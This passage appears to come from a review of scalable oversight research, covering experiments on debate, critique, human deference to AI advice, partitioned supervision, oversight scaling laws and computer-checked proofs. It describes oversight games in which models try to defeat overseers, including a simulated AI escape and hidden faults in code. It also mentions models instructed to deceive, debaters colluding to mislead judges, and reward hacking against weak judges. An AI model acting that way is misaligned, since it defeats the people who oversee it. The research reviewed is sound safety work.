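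In an ordinary comparison, the better of two proofs may still be wrong. Debate can avoid this weakness by having one side argue that a proof is valid and the other that it isn't. Exactly one side is right, so choosing between them also gives a verdict on the proof. But the judge can still be swayed by surface features of the arguments.

A less obvious problem with critique is that a judge can reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason. If the flawed solutions in a test are also the untidy ones, a judge who rejects untidy work will get every verdict right without finding any errors. Most experiments record only the verdict. *FindTheFlaws* therefore supplies long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban (an artificial language). Most of the flawed solutions come with experts' notes on what is wrong, which researchers can use to check whether a judge found the actual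 flaw.

It is also unclear whether critics will keep up with the work they criticise. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that larger models are better critics but also write answers that are harder to criticise.

### People who consult a model that is usually right

An influential 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues seemed to show that very simple help is enough, because people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues re-examined the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* (2026). On factual questions, participants who answered correctly had taken fewer turns in the conversation (4.5 on average, against 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly), and participants did best when they had not talked to the model at all.

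Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy could score higher than either the person or the model alone. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of a set of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, which gives a score of 60%. The model is right 75% of the time, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. If the person copies the model whenever they don't know the answer, they score 20% + 0.8 × 75%, or 80%, without finding a flaw in anything the model wrote. The strategy would add nothing with a later model that already knows everything the person knows.

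The transcripts fit this explanation but don't prove it. People probably talk longer about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern. Deferring also wouldn't explain the gains on Bowman's other task, which used questions about long stories that participants had no time to read in full. On those questions, conversation length was unrelated to accuracy.

Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary experiment with 192 people. Each person answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. They answered first alone and then again after questioning GPT-3.5. Half of them also read arguments the model had written for both answers, much like a debate with one turn per side. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's own answer was right on three of each person's four.

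The main experiment gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the UK each judged 48 questions on the same subjects. For each question, they first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research without other AI tools, they gave a final estimate. About half of them also received a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested they research to check its answer.

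| Experiment | Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | People before any help | 55% |
| Preliminary | GPT-3.5 alone | 75% |
| Preliminary | People after questioning GPT-3.5 | 69% |
| Preliminary | The same, with arguments for both answers | 73% |
| Main | GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| Main | People with GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% |
| Main | The same, with suggested research questions | 73% |

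People with help did not do better in either experiment than someone who copied the model's answers. In the preliminary experiment, people who only questioned the model did significantly worse than the model. People who also saw arguments for both answers did not do significantly worse than the model, but the gap between the two groups was small enough to be chance.

A longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), reports the more encouraging finding that people who had seen arguments for both sides were right more often when the model's original answer was wrong. Oversight matters most in these cases, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. They also read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer despite the model's wrong original answer. In 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people got the model to contradict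 itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions would not work on a model whose mistakes are consistent with one another.

In the main experiment, GPT-4's suggested research questions made no significant difference overall. They seemed to do slight harm among the first 67 people, but not among the other 39, who earned a bonus for correct answers. Experts who looked at the questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

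A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing any AI answers, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored below 60%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answers lowered anyone's score.

### Confidence in wrong answers

The 106 participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research than before it, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

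Careful research can reasonably make someone more confident in a wrong answer, because it sometimes turns up support for one. Suppose someone is 75% sure of the model's answer, and research finds support for 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. Finding support should raise their confidence to 79%, and finding none should lower it to 50%. Their average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to about 71%. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead, so they probably gave too much weight to support or too little to its absence.

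Their comments suggest the same. Several treated finding nothing against the AI's answer as a reason to believe it, and one reported having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The research was still of some use, because they moved further towards the model's right answers than towards its wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues tested simple kinds of help on two-choice questions and did not try debates with several rounds. They say that their results reveal little about how promising scalable oversight is in general, and that the bias may be weaker with better methods or expert judges.

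### Debates about contested claims

Full debates have done better, at least against a weak alternative. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true or false, before and after getting help. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources, and the participant could question them. In others, a single copy argued for a side the researchers chose at random.

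| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate beat the single adviser by about 10 percentage points overall. The advantage was 15.2 points among people with mainstream views but only 4.7 points, which could be due to chance, among sceptics. The version published at the NeurIPS conference, also called *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, adds claims about climate change and reports an advantage of 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

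A single adviser was most harmful when it argued against a judge whose initial answer was correct. In those sessions, judges kept their correct answer only 49% of the time. An opposing debater gives such a judge reasons to keep that answer.

However, this adviser was easy to beat. It argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so judges who copied it would score about 50%. In the experiments by Recchia and colleagues, the model gave its own answer, and judges who copied it would score 75%. They knew of no published test in which human judges using a scalable oversight method had beaten a leading model that chose its own side. So the COVID-19 results show that debate protects people from an adviser that is often wrong, but not that it beats trusting one that is usually right. Testing with an adviser that is often wrong is still worthwhile, since a developer who already knew that a model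 was usually right would have less need to oversee it.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), participants chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The statements covered topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Reading a conversation with a single adviser did not help.

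The participants started below 50% partly because the researchers had made sure that about half of them held a false general belief about the subject. Debate corrected some false beliefs, but the final score of 57.6% was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages imply that only about 92 people judged the debates, so that difference could be due to chance. In another version, a weighted vote among several judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

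AI judges gained less consistently. After reading debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not quite statistically significant. Carro and colleagues also review earlier experiments, in which debate helped when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

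Developers can also use debates during training, where the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a test with a deliberately weakened AI judge. Accuracy was lowest when the judge saw only the model's answer, higher when it also saw an opponent's reply, and highest when the model could then respond. With that extra turn, the weak judge produced nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge did without it.

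### Specialists who can only rule things out

A cardiologist who cannot diagnose a difficult case may still be certain that the patient doesn't have heart disease. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show that judgments like this are enough to estimate how often an AI system is right, even if no single person could answer the questions.

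Suppose every question has four options, each from a different field. The organisers send each question to one of the four fields' specialists, chosen at random, and ask only whether the option from their field is right. A "yes" identifies the right answer, while a "no" rules out one of the three wrong options. Because the specialist is chosen at random, each wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out.

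Let A be the AI's accuracy, and let q be the share of "no" questions on which the AI's answer is not the option that the specialist ruled out. When the AI is right, it always avoids the ruled-out option. When it is wrong, it has picked one of three wrong options, so it avoids the ruled-out one two thirds of the time. Therefore

q = A + (1 − A) × 2/3 = (2 + A)/3

and solving for A gives

A = 3q − 2

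If the AI avoids the ruled-out option on 90% of questions, its estimated accuracy is 70%. An AI that guesses at random avoids it 75% of the time, and the formula correctly gives an accuracy of 25%. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many samples.

The method needs more labels than an answer key would, because multiplying q by three also multiplies its random error by three. To match the precision of n questions with known answers takes

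n × (1 + 2/A)

"no" answers, or about 3.9 times as many when the AI is 70% accurate. Specialists' mistakes also have a larger effect. If 5% of the "no" answers wrongly rule out the right option, an AI that is 70% accurate will appear to be 61% accurate.

Yin and colleagues made their "no" answers from existing answer keys, so the simulated specialists in their tests never made mistakes. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, their estimates averaged 77.0%, close to the 78.0% from the full key, but varied widely from run to run. They also used such labels to choose between designs for AI agents, and the resulting agents did better than agents designed by hand.

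This approach makes good use of judges who know something but not enough to grade a whole answer. It measures a system's accuracy but doesn't show which of the remaining answers are right. It also needs a fixed list of options that covers every possibility. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open problems can take this form, for example when engineers who each maintain one part of a program rule out their own part as the source of a fault. Such a list seems hard to write for a new proof or a research plan.

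### When the AI is much more capable than its overseer

Help that works when the AI is slightly more capable than the judge may fail when the gap is large. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this by having AI models of different abilities play four games, each between an overseer and a model trying to defeat oversight. Depending on the game, the overseer had to judge a debate, find a hidden fault in a program, identify a secret killer in the party game Mafia, or stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story.

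The researchers rated the models with Elo scores, which chess players use. These work like Bradley–Terry scores on a different scale, so that a lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the time. They estimated each model's general ability from its Chatbot Arena score, then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the AI was 400 points more capable than its overseer:

| Game | Oversight succeeds |
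|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

Debate looks much the best, but a judge who picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time.

These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step must succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose the game favours the overseer by 600 points when both sides are equally capable. If the AI is 400 points more capable, direct oversight succeeds 76% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 91% of the time each, or 83% together. Four steps of 100 points succeed 80% of the time together. If the game favours neither side, adding steps makes failure more likely.

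More capable models were better at judging debates on a set of factual questions, but not better at winning them. This seems promising for debate, but Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions did not get harder as the judges improved. The better judges may have known more of the answers, so the result doesn't show that they were better at weighing arguments.

The games are also simplified. Engels and colleagues instructed models to deceive instead of training them to, and they acknowledge that two capable debaters might cooperate to mislead the judge. They measure general ability using public votes, which may partly reflect what people like.

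### Research that is hard to break into parts

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that existing methods may not work on some of the most important tasks. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones that have no clear criteria for success. People judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, but are systematically wrong about others. Bowkis and colleagues say that much of the research on whether an advanced AI is safe belongs to this second group.

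One obstacle they see to breaking such research into smaller judgments is that some of the parts will still be fuzzy. For example, a judge may have to decide how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much larger one, and experts may disagree about that. Breaking up the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody has established how often that is so.

The other obstacle is combining the parts. Suppose ten studies each find that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of missing a danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being wrong in a way that hides the danger, the chance is at least 10%. A judge could assess every study correctly and still be far too confident in the combined conclusion. The same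 problem arises when a developer pools judgments from annotators who all prefer long answers.

This argument is about future research, so experiments have not settled it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight methods on tasks that only experts can judge, using the experts' judgments as the answer key. They also want tests in which pieces of evidence depend on one another, a feature that two-choice exam questions lack.

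### When a computer can give the verdict

Some crisp tasks can be graded outright without a human expert. For example, Landymore calls the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis almost unreadable, but a computer has checked every step. For a computer to check a proof, someone has to write it in a formal language such as Lean, in which each step must follow from definitions, axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. The checking program then accepts or rejects the proof, and neither length nor a confident tone can affect this absolute judgment.

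A person still has to check that the formal statement means what it should. Suppose an AI proves a theorem about all numbers that are greater than 5 and less than 3. The computer will accept the proof, because no such numbers exist and so any claim about all of them is true. A real mistake of this kind would be harder to spot, perhaps in a definition that leaves out the difficult cases. But a statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, so an evaluator who could not check the proof by reading it is left with a manageable task, which is the aim of scalable oversight.

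Checking a proof by computer also doesn't settle whether the theorem was worth proving, whether the proof helps anyone understand it, or which of two valid proofs is better. Mathematicians have to judge these things, and comparison is the natural way to judge the last. Some programs can also be formally proved to meet their specifications, but that doesn't show that the specifications describe what users need. A legal argument usually depends on interpretation and disputed facts, so there is no complete formal statement to check.

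Researchers could still use computer-checked proofs to study human judges. They could write out valid and invalid proofs in ordinary prose and ask people who cannot follow the mathematics to choose between one of each. By making the invalid proof longer and tidier in half the pairs, they could measure how much the judges rely on appearance, and whether a debate or a critique reduces that reliance. The results would apply most directly to mathematics, and developers would need other evidence before relying on the same judges to evaluate legal advice or research plans.
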